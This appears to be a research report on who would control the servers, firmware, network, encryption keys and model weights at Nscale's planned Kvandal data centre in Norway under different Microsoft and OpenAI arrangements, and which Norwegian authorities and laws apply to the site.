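According to Red Hat's *Post install bare metal configuration*, an administrator can use these controllers to switch a server on or off, erase its disks, install a new operating system, and change the firmware or its settings. Nvidia's manual for the switches in its GB200 racks describes a controller that has its own network port and helps with firmware updates and attestation. A rack of this type contains 27 trays of computing and switching equipment, so Microsoft's Rubins at Kvandal would come with more than 10,000 controllers. Nobody will manage that many by hand, so the accounts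 that control the management software are especially important.

Someone with access to a server's controller ordinarily cannot open an encrypted file, but they could replace the server's software. If the tenant didn't notice, it might later send its key to the altered machine. Attestation is meant to detect such changes. Without it, even a tenant with sole control of the operating system could still depend on the honesty of whoever manages the hardware.

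### If OpenAI had rented bare metal from Nscale

Under the 2025 plan, OpenAI could have rented whole servers directly from Nscale for its sole use. OpenAI never signed a contract, so this arrangement is hypothetical, but it shows the most control an AI developer could expect without owning the machines.

Nscale would probably have kept control of the servers' management controllers, because it would have been responsible for repairs. It advertises monitoring across all its machines and automatic repair of faults, which would be difficult without them. Lambda, an American company that also rents out GB300 servers, keeps the controllers on its new bare-metal service and runs a separate network processor in each server. The customer gets direct use of the main processor, memory, GPUs, disks and TPM. Other providers give users more access. CERN's *BMC access*, written for users of the European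 physics laboratory's computers, explains how they can obtain a controller's login details themselves.

Lambda reports that leading AI developers often want direct control of firmware, and OpenAI would have been in a good position to ask for it. OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes working with outside partners to make their hardware meet OpenAI's security requirements. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers so it took control of hardware* reports that OpenAI turned from owning sites to controlling the equipment inside them. Nvidia and the server maker would still have written most of the firmware, so OpenAI could realistically have demanded at most a say over which versions Nscale installed and a way to check them.

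Nscale would also have run the network switches and the connections out of the building. Its engineers could have cut OpenAI's connection or seen how much data was moving, but OpenAI would have encrypted the contents. OpenAI could also have restricted where its servers sent data. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) describes blocking all outgoing traffic from the company's research systems except to approved destinations, which makes it harder for an intruder to send the weights elsewhere.

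Nscale's bare-metal clusters come without preinstalled software, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale raises $1.1B round backed by Nvidia* (2025), so OpenAI would have installed its own operating system. OpenAI would also have created the user accounts on the servers, while Nscale's staff would have used separate accounts in the rental system to assign, restart or take back machines. Some storage might have been on a shared system run by Nscale, but OpenAI could have encrypted the weights before uploading them.

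OpenAI would almost certainly have insisted on holding the keys. Stargate Norway was its first European data centre project under the OpenAI for Countries programme. In its 2025 security statement for that programme, OpenAI promises to oversee everyone with access to its models and says that "no individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval". Letting Nscale's engineers use the keys would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

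A tenant that chose Nscale's managed software instead would save a lot of work, but it would give Nscale much more administrative control and have to take some of Nscale's security claims on trust. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of companies that rent out GPUs, that they could not get access to any GPUs on Nscale's platform to test it.

### If Microsoft runs its own cloud on the servers

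This is the most likely arrangement for the capacity Microsoft has under contract. In October 2025 Nscale said the chips planned for Loughton would power Azure, and Microsoft's remarks about serving its cloud customers from Norway suggest the same purpose at Kvandal. Microsoft does not seem to have published what rights it has over servers it rents from companies like Nscale, so its powers at the site are inferred from what it would need to run a cloud there.

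Microsoft manages its many servers with automated systems, so it will probably want its software to reach the management controllers directly. Nscale's engineers also need some information from the controllers to find a failing fan or a leaking pipe. The companies could agree to give Microsoft full control of them and Nscale read-only access to the alerts. Alternatively, Nscale could retain control and carry out Microsoft's requests through an automated interface, as Lambda does for its customers. Lambda developed that interface partly because the largest AI companies run their own clouds and want rented machines to fit into them.

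Microsoft would probably test and approve new firmware before anyone installed it, since a bad update could disable thousands of GPUs. It would also connect the servers to its own global network and decide which traffic could enter or leave. Nscale might maintain the cables and perhaps the switches.

Microsoft would probably have almost complete control of the software, from the operating system up. To offer Azure from Kvandal, it would need to install its own software on the servers, including the hypervisor, and manage the accounts and storage. Nscale would not need a login on those machines, and its engineers might repair them without knowing which company's model they were running.

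Microsoft would hold the keys to models it developed. It would probably also control the keys for OpenAI models that it serves under its licence. OpenAI's rule about direct approval doesn't necessarily prevent this, because OpenAI can give approval through a contract. But OpenAI would then have to rely on Microsoft to decide which engineers got access from day to day.

Other evidence points to Nscale owning the chips, but Deutscher calls the Norwegian agreement a "GPU hosting" deal, which could suggest that Microsoft brings its own. Microsoft and Nscale's plan for West Virginia combines a multi-year period of computing services with a long-term lease of the data centre, according to AAP, the Australian news agency. If they did the same at Kvandal, Microsoft might start with Nscale's servers and later install its own, and Nscale would lose whatever administrative control it had over the old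 ones.

### If OpenAI uses Microsoft's cloud at Kvandal

If some of the computing power that OpenAI plans to get through Microsoft came from Kvandal, OpenAI would be Microsoft's subtenant there. Microsoft would have the same powers over the controllers, firmware, physical network and host operating system as it has for any other Azure customer, with Nscale doing some of the work. OpenAI's administrators would work one level above that, inside the virtual machines or clusters that Microsoft gave them.

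OpenAI's 2024 account of its research systems, which already ran on Azure, shows how it and Microsoft can divide the rest. OpenAI verified its users with Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, and used its own program, AccessManager, to decide what each user could reach. Nobody could open the storage that held sensitive weights until several people had approved, and the permission expired after a set time. The weights were in Azure storage, which users reached over private connections, and Azure checked each request.

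This gives OpenAI a good deal of control over its own employees but less over Microsoft. If Microsoft's identity service failed or was compromised, OpenAI's approval rules might not help much. OpenAI wrote that it used key management services for sensitive information but did not name the company that ran them. Azure lets customers manage their own keys in hardware security modules that Microsoft operates. Customers can also keep keys outside Azure for some purposes, but a running model still needs readable weights on Microsoft's machines.

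OpenAI may have changed this design since 2024, and the account covers research systems rather than those that answer users' questions. OpenAI's later rules seem broadly similar. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encryption of weights in storage and in transit, multi-factor login and approval by several people among the measures in OpenAI's 2026 framework.

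OpenAI could also decide that Kvandal is unsuitable for some of its models. In its statement on OpenAI for Countries, the company promises to review the risks before each deployment and warns that some advanced models may be too risky for certain environments. As an Azure customer, OpenAI would need detailed information from Microsoft about Nscale's building and staff to make that judgement.

In the table below, "documented" means that a company has described the practice for its products or systems in general. None of these descriptions is specific to Kvandal.

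| Power | OpenAI on Nscale's bare metal | Microsoft's cloud on Nscale's servers | OpenAI on Microsoft's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | Nscale (inferred) | Microsoft, perhaps sharing with Nscale (inferred) | Microsoft, perhaps sharing with Nscale (inferred) |
| Firmware | Nscale installs it, OpenAI may approve versions (inferred) | Microsoft approves versions (inferred) | Microsoft approves versions (inferred) |
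| Network | Nscale runs it, OpenAI encrypts its traffic (inferred) | Microsoft (inferred) | Microsoft runs it (inferred); OpenAI limits its own outgoing traffic (documented, 2024) |
| Host operating system | OpenAI, since Nscale supplies no preinstalled software (documented) | Microsoft (inferred) | Microsoft (inferred) |
| User accounts | OpenAI on the servers, Nscale in the rental system (inferred) | Microsoft (inferred) | OpenAI grants access, using Microsoft's identity service (documented, 2024) |
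| Storage | OpenAI on local drives, Nscale on any shared system (inferred) | Microsoft (inferred) | Microsoft provides it, OpenAI approves access to weights (documented, 2024) |
| Encryption keys | OpenAI (inferred from its security policy) | Microsoft, unless a customer brings its own (inferred) | OpenAI sets the rules, Microsoft may run the key store (inferred) |

### When a technician replaces a failed drive

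Suppose a drive holding part of a model's encrypted weights fails in a server at Kvandal. Someone has to notice the fault, move the work to another machine, swap the drive and deal with the old one. The same Nscale technician could make the swap in all three arrangements, but who gives the instructions and who holds the key would depend on the arrangement.

If OpenAI had rented the server as bare metal, Nscale's monitoring would probably have raised the alarm. Nscale would have asked for permission to work on the server, and an OpenAI engineer would have moved the model elsewhere and shut the server down. The technician could then have replaced the drive without logging in. OpenAI would have deleted the old drive's key, making its data unreadable even if the drive went missing. OpenAI would also have been wise to run attestation before sending the server a new key, because somebody had just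 opened it.

If Microsoft runs its cloud on the server, its software would probably detect the fault and move the work automatically. Microsoft would then send Nscale a repair order with the server's location and the drive's serial number. The technician wouldn't need to know what the drive stores. Microsoft could delete the key without asking anyone, but it would rely on Nscale to remove the right drive and record what happened to it. A mistake in the paperwork would be embarrassing, but it shouldn't expose the model if the encryption is good.

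If OpenAI is Microsoft's customer, it might never hear that a drive had failed. Cloud storage systems usually keep several copies of a file on different drives, so OpenAI's model would keep running while Microsoft and Nscale arranged the repair. OpenAI could withdraw the key to its weights, but that would lock every copy encrypted with it, which makes no sense for one broken drive. OpenAI would have to trust Microsoft to erase or destroy the old drive, and Microsoft might be relying on Nscale to do it. In a 2024 post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI asked data centres for data destruction and two-person rules, but only Microsoft could enforce such terms against Nscale.

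The key matters more than the drive in each case. If someone left the key on the same server without further protection, a technician who stole the whole server could get both.

### Would European ownership give Europe control of the models?

Companies often describe data centres in Europe as "sovereign", which can refer to where the data is stored, who owns the building or who controls the AI model. Nscale advertises "sovereign data handling" in its data centres. In 2025 it said its Portuguese site would give European customers "sovereign AI solutions within the EU" while also supplying Microsoft, and it has described Stargate UK as particularly focused on "sovereign workloads". Europeans do not necessarily control the models in a site just because it is owned by a British company whose largest shareholder is a Norwegian investor.

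If an American model ran on Microsoft's cloud there, Nscale could switch off the machines, but it couldn't inspect the model, change its behaviour or keep a usable copy. Microsoft or the model's developer would decide which version ran, who could use it and when to withdraw it. OpenAI is open about wanting this kind of control. Its OpenAI for Countries statement describes working closely with the US government and lists promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI" among its aims.

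Switching off Kvandal would also have little effect on the model, because copies would keep running in other countries. Microsoft could move its customers to those copies if it had enough spare capacity. The developer would still worry about security at Kvandal because, as elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre that runs them. If the developer didn't trust the site, it could keep its best model off it.

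The chips are a better argument for the European claim. If an American company stopped serving European customers, thousands of advanced GPUs would still be in Norway, and no one could move them abroad with a software command. Nscale could erase the servers and rent them to a European developer, or to a company running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. A country with no large AI data centres would first have to find chips, power and buildings. Owning Kvandal would save Europe years, even if the replacement model were less capable than the one it lost.

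This advantage depends on circumstances that Nscale doesn't fully control. While Microsoft's contract is in force, Nscale can't hand the servers to someone else without risking a huge claim for damages and losing the rent that supports its loans. It would still need firmware and drivers from Nvidia. Governments may have legal powers to intervene, but those don't come from Nscale's ownership of the halls.

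European customers might also care more about their own data than about the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats protecting the user's questions and answers as separate from protecting the model. A Norwegian hospital could use an American model at Kvandal under a system that hid patients' records from Nscale's and Microsoft's administrators. The hospital would then have good control over its data, which might be all it wanted, but no control over the model.

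A Norwegian company that needed control of the model too could rent bare-metal servers from Nscale, perhaps in the half of the campus with no known tenant. It would need to run a model whose weights it was free to keep and modify, and to hold the encryption keys itself. It could have nearly the same administrative control in a building owned by an American company, but with less assurance that the machines would stay available in a political crisis.

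## Which company answers to the Norwegian authorities, and can they change who controls the site?

Nscale Norway AS is probably the company that answers to the Norwegian authorities for Kvandal. It seems to be the former joint venture with Aker under a new name, and it fits the legal definition of a data centre operator better than Nordscale or Microsoft does. Regulators can audit and fine an operator, and in a crisis they can order it to run its services from Norway. The government could also block a sale of the company on national security grounds, but none of these powers would give Norway access to a model stored at the site.

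### Who counts as the operator

Norway's new Electronic Communications Act, in force since January 2025, also covers data centres. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 1 (2024–2025)* (2024), the Act as passed, counts a company as a data centre operator if it sells others access to a data centre service, meaning somewhere to install, connect and run computing equipment, with physical security, power and cooling. A company also counts if it runs a data centre with more than a certain amount of subscribed electrical power, even purely for its own use. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), the regulation that fills in the details, sets that threshold at 0.5 MW, and Kvandal is to have 230 MW.

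Neither test depends on who owns the land, the halls or the chips, but the mention of subscribed power suggests that the relevant company is the one with the grid connection. In December 2025, Norway's energy regulator, NVE, licensed Aker Nscale AS to build, own and operate the transformers and cables that supply the halls (NVE, 2025). According to NVE's letter, the grid company Nordkraft Industrinett had allotted Aker Nscale 130 MW, and Aker Nscale wanted to run the electrical equipment itself. NVE also wrote that the developer owned the land, which suggests that Aker's land companies no longer held it by then.

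The name Aker Nscale is no longer used. Nscale Norway's *Høringsinnspill for oppdatering av NVF*, a comment on technical rules for the grid, describes the company as the Norwegian part of Nscale, formerly AkerNscale. The simplest explanation is that the joint venture company changed its name after Aker left. If so, the company that holds the electrical licence also owns 51% of Nordscale. Nscale could instead have moved the business into a different company. NVE's *Anleggskonsesjon* (2025), the licence, gives the holder's organisation number as 932 524 678. A Norwegian company keeps its number when it changes its name, so looking up this number should show which happened.

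Nscale seems to fit the definition of an operator better than Nordscale, the main alternative. An operator has to tell the regulator about its services, public-sector customers and subscribed power, and Nscale is better placed to report all three. Fafo's *Datasenternæringen i Norge* (2026) also describes operators as often hiring separate companies to run and maintain their buildings, which is close to what Nscale has done. Nordscale might have to register as well, because it is to manage the buildings, the second test covers whoever "runs" a data centre, and the definition does not limit a site to one operator.

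Microsoft is less likely to be the operator, because it would sell cloud computing from Kvandal rather than space for other companies' servers, and the known power allotment went to Aker Nscale. That could change if Microsoft later leased a whole building and took over the building's power subscription.

### Registration and security duties

An operator must register with Nkom, the Norwegian communications authority, before it starts business, though DCD (2025) gives an earlier deadline for new sites, before building. Under the regulation's wording, Nscale may not need to register Kvandal until the first hall is about to open. Fafo counted 115 data centres and 61 commercial operators on the register on 7 August 2026. It is unclear whether Kvandal was one of the data centres and, if so, which company registered it. Any entry might use a different name, since the site is now also called Nscale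 Narvik (Sævold, 2026, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*).

An entry made now should be more informative than one from 2025. CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary of rules that took effect on 1 July 2026, reports that operators must also name the building's owner. A complete entry for Kvandal would therefore show who is legally responsible for the site and which Nscale company owns the halls.

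Under the regulation, an operator must assess its risks, control and log access to its systems, hold emergency exercises and report serious security breaches to Nkom. It must also check that its suppliers and contractors follow the rules. Nscale Norway could hire Nordscale to run the buildings and another firm to guard them, but if Nscale Norway is the operator, it would still be responsible for their security. If Nkom isn't satisfied with the operator's answers, it can order an independent audit at the operator's expense.

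Nkom's strongest power is to order operators, in a crisis, to run and maintain their services with staff and technical systems in Norway. At Kvandal, this could force Nscale to move administrative work from London to Narvik. It is less clear how the order would work for Microsoft's cloud, which depends on identity and management systems spread over many countries. The order might not even bind Microsoft, because it would go to the data centre operator. Nkom can also require operators to restore service to important public users first after an outage. Neither power lets Nkom take over the site or demand encryption keys.

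Nkom can fine a company up to 5% of its turnover in the previous financial year. If all the rent from Microsoft's first agreement, about $1.24 billion a year, went to Nscale Norway, the maximum fine would be about $62 million. Until that rent starts to arrive, the maximum could be small.

### The missing study of waste heat

The only known enforcement case at Kvandal concerns energy. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which can warm nearby homes or greenhouses. The Energy Act requires anyone building a data centre of more than 2 MW in Norway to study whether somebody could use the heat, and NVE must approve the study before construction begins.

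Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) reports that Nscale started building without submitting the study. NVE raised this with Nscale in the summer of 2026. On 29 September, NVE announced that it had ordered the company to submit the study by 15 November and warned of a fine if it didn't. Inga Nordberg, a director at NVE, said the omission was serious and breached the Energy Act.

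The fine is a *tvangsmulkt*, which is meant to make a company comply rather than punish it for past conduct. It typically grows until the company complies. Nscale could have avoided it by submitting the study on time. It is not publicly known whether Nscale did so, and there is no public report of NVE imposing the fine.

The press report names only "Nscale". The order most likely went to Nscale Norway, because NVE had licensed the same project to Aker Nscale less than a year earlier, but this needs to be checked against the order itself. The case shows that NVE holds Nscale responsible for construction, rather than Nordkraft, Aker or OpenAI. The case has not obviously slowed the work. HENT's contract for two more buildings became public on 2 September, between NVE's first approach and its order.

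### What the energy authorities could take away

Nscale owns the electrical equipment inside the fence but depends on others for power. NVE says it has given Nordkraft Industrinett permission to build a larger substation next to the campus, with 420-kilovolt cables to Statnett's Kvandal substation 1.6 km away. The campus will therefore probably still connect to the national grid through a Nordkraft company when it reaches full size.

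Since July 2026 the government has been able to order grid companies to prioritize a particular customer when national security requires it. Other customers can then lose capacity they have reserved, though not capacity they are already using. CMS quotes the energy ministry as saying that customers are protected only if they are connected and using the power, even if they have already invested. If no hall at Kvandal is running yet, the whole 230 MW reservation could in principle be lost. Once the first halls open, only the capacity reserved for later stages would be at risk. The ministry expects compensation to be limited, which could matter to banks considering loans for the second half of the campus.

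The government means this to be a narrow exception, and nothing suggests that it plans to use it at Kvandal. If it did, Nscale would still own the halls and decide who entered them, but it might not have enough electricity to use them fully.

### Merger control and the roll-up

In August 2025 Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale asked the competition authority to assess their joint control of the three companies behind the project. The authority can stop a deal that would significantly reduce competition, but that test does not cover foreign ownership or the security of model weights. The partners argued that the deal raised no competition problem because Aker was not active in the data centre market anywhere. They filed a simplified notification, a shorter form for deals that are unlikely to harm competition. The deal closed in October 2025, so the authority presumably allowed it.

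Aker's departure in March 2026 raised the question of whether the companies had to notify the competition authority. A move from joint to sole control normally counts as a separate deal under competition law. But companies have to notify the authority only if their combined turnover in Norway exceeds 1 billion kroner and at least two of them have more than 100 million kroner each.

When one partner buys out the other, the turnover that counts is normally that of the buyer and the joint venture. Aker's would not have counted, because Aker was the seller. Aker Nscale had no halls in operation in 2025 and probably had very little revenue, so the roll-up probably fell below the threshold. The timing fits. Aker completed its part 18 days after announcing the deal, whereas the authority's first review can take up to 25 working days and the parties must wait for it to finish. (Simple cases can go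 faster, so this is not proof.)

### The Security Act

The strongest powers over ownership are in the Security Act, which protects functions the state cannot do without, such as defence and the energy supply. A ministry can bring a company under the Act if it handles classified information or controls systems or infrastructure important enough to those functions. Size alone doesn't qualify a data centre. The Act would probably cover a campus that Norwegian hospitals or the armed forces relied on, but it might not cover one that mainly served Microsoft's customers in other countries. Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) takes data centres in general seriously. Its *Høringbrev* compares them to factories for digital services and lists mobile networks and industrial control systems among the things they support.

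No decision to bring Kvandal, Nscale Norway or Nordscale under the Act is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none has been made, because ministries do not routinely publish such decisions.

If a ministry brought Nscale Norway under the Act, anyone buying a third or more of the company would have to notify the authorities, and the government could block the purchase or attach conditions. Parliament voted in 2023 to tighten the ownership rules, including by lowering the threshold to 10%. Lovdata's English translation, *Act relating to national security (Security Act)* (2018), lists these changes as not yet in force, though they may have taken effect since. With a 10% threshold, a large new investor in Nscale's British parent might have to notify Norway because of the Kvandal site.

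The Act could also affect who works at the site. A ministry can designate halls or equipment as needing special protection, and can require people to get official clearance before entering. Clearance would be stricter than data centres' own background checks, and Nscale's foreign recruits could find it especially hard to get. NSM could inspect the company's security and order improvements. Nscale would still run the site, but with less freedom to choose its staff and suppliers.

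The government also has an emergency power to stop an activity or sale that poses more than a minor risk to national security, even if the company falls outside the Act's ordinary rules. In 2021 it used this power to block the sale of the Norwegian engine maker Bergen Engines to a Russian-controlled group. At Kvandal, the power could matter most if Nscale defaulted on its loans and the government rejected the buyer the banks had found.

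### What parliament may add

In July 2026 Norway's digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, rejected calls to license data centres and warned that a licensing system might breach European Economic Area (EEA) law, according to Digi.no's *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026). By November Tung had lost the post and the government had changed its position. *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026), from Norway's News in English, reports that the government is now preparing licences with conditions for both establishing and operating data centres, and wants the rules ready by autumn 2027.

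Statnett has stopped granting new grid reservations to data centres until 1 August 2027 at the latest. Kvandal already has 230 MW reserved, so the freeze is most obviously a problem for the partners' old ambition to add another 290 MW. Some existing reservations are affected too, and Sævold reports that only six of the 24 due for connection before August can go ahead as normal.

On 3 December 2026, five parties with 140 of the 169 seats in parliament agreed on a broader package (Sævold 2026, *Datasenter-forlik på Stortinget*). They want the government to propose stricter reporting on data centres' real owners, subcontractors and customers, and on what customers use the computing power for. They also ask the government to assess how the Security Act could protect national control, and whether especially important data centres need Norwegian owners.

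These requests for studies and proposals don't change anything at Kvandal yet. A national ownership rule would be the most dramatic outcome because Nscale might have to sell part of the site to a Norwegian company only a year or two after buying out Aker. It would also be legally difficult. EEA law restricts discrimination against owners from other member countries, although it allows exceptions for security. Nscale's parent is British and could not rely on EEA rules as fully as a Swedish company, but Norway's constitution requires full compensation when the state takes private property. Stricter reporting seems much more likely, and it could reveal whose models run at Kvandal, at least to the authorities.

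### Who could hand over stored data

Since July 2026, data centre operators in Norway have had to keep up-to-date records of their customers' names and contact details, and of the location of any equipment the customers own. Nkom, NSM, the police and the security service PST can each demand information about particular customers when certain conditions are met, CMS reports. For Kvandal, Nscale would probably name Microsoft, but it might not know which companies were renting from Microsoft.

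Customer records don't include what is on the servers. To get that, the police would normally need to carry out a search or get a court order for a company to hand it over. During a search they can also order people who work with a computer system to help them get into it, but a technician in Bjerkvik who has never had a password or an encryption key can't help much.

The table assumes that Microsoft runs its own cloud on Nscale's servers and holds the keys, which is likely but not documented.

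| Company | What it could probably hand over | What it probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| Nordscale | Maintenance records, plus entry logs and camera footage if it runs those systems | Anything stored on the servers |
| Nscale | Its contract with Microsoft, repair records, the servers and their encrypted drives | Readable files |
| Microsoft | Its customers' names, their account records and any files it can decrypt | Files encrypted with keys that only the customer holds |

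Nscale could hand over much more if a tenant used its managed storage and let Nscale keep the encryption keys. So an investigator would want to know what kind of service the tenant had bought before deciding where to send the order.

Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American authorities can order an American cloud provider to produce data it controls even if the data is stored abroad, so they would have little reason to contact anyone in Norway. Nscale's ownership of the halls would not prevent this, and Nscale might never learn of the order. Norway's Supreme Court has also allowed a search of data stored abroad. In 2019 it let the police search the foreign-stored data of the music service Tidal, using access from Tidal's office in Norway. Norwegian police could try something similar with Microsoft's Norwegian subsidiary, but local staff may not have access to customers' files.

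European privacy law limits when companies may give personal data to foreign authorities. This gives some protection to a hospital's patient records but much less to model weights, which are not usually personal data. If OpenAI's weights were at Kvandal and only OpenAI could release the decryption key, Microsoft might have nothing readable in storage to hand over. But an American court could send its order to OpenAI, which would have other copies. Norwegian police could seize the racks, but they would get only the encrypted files on the drives.
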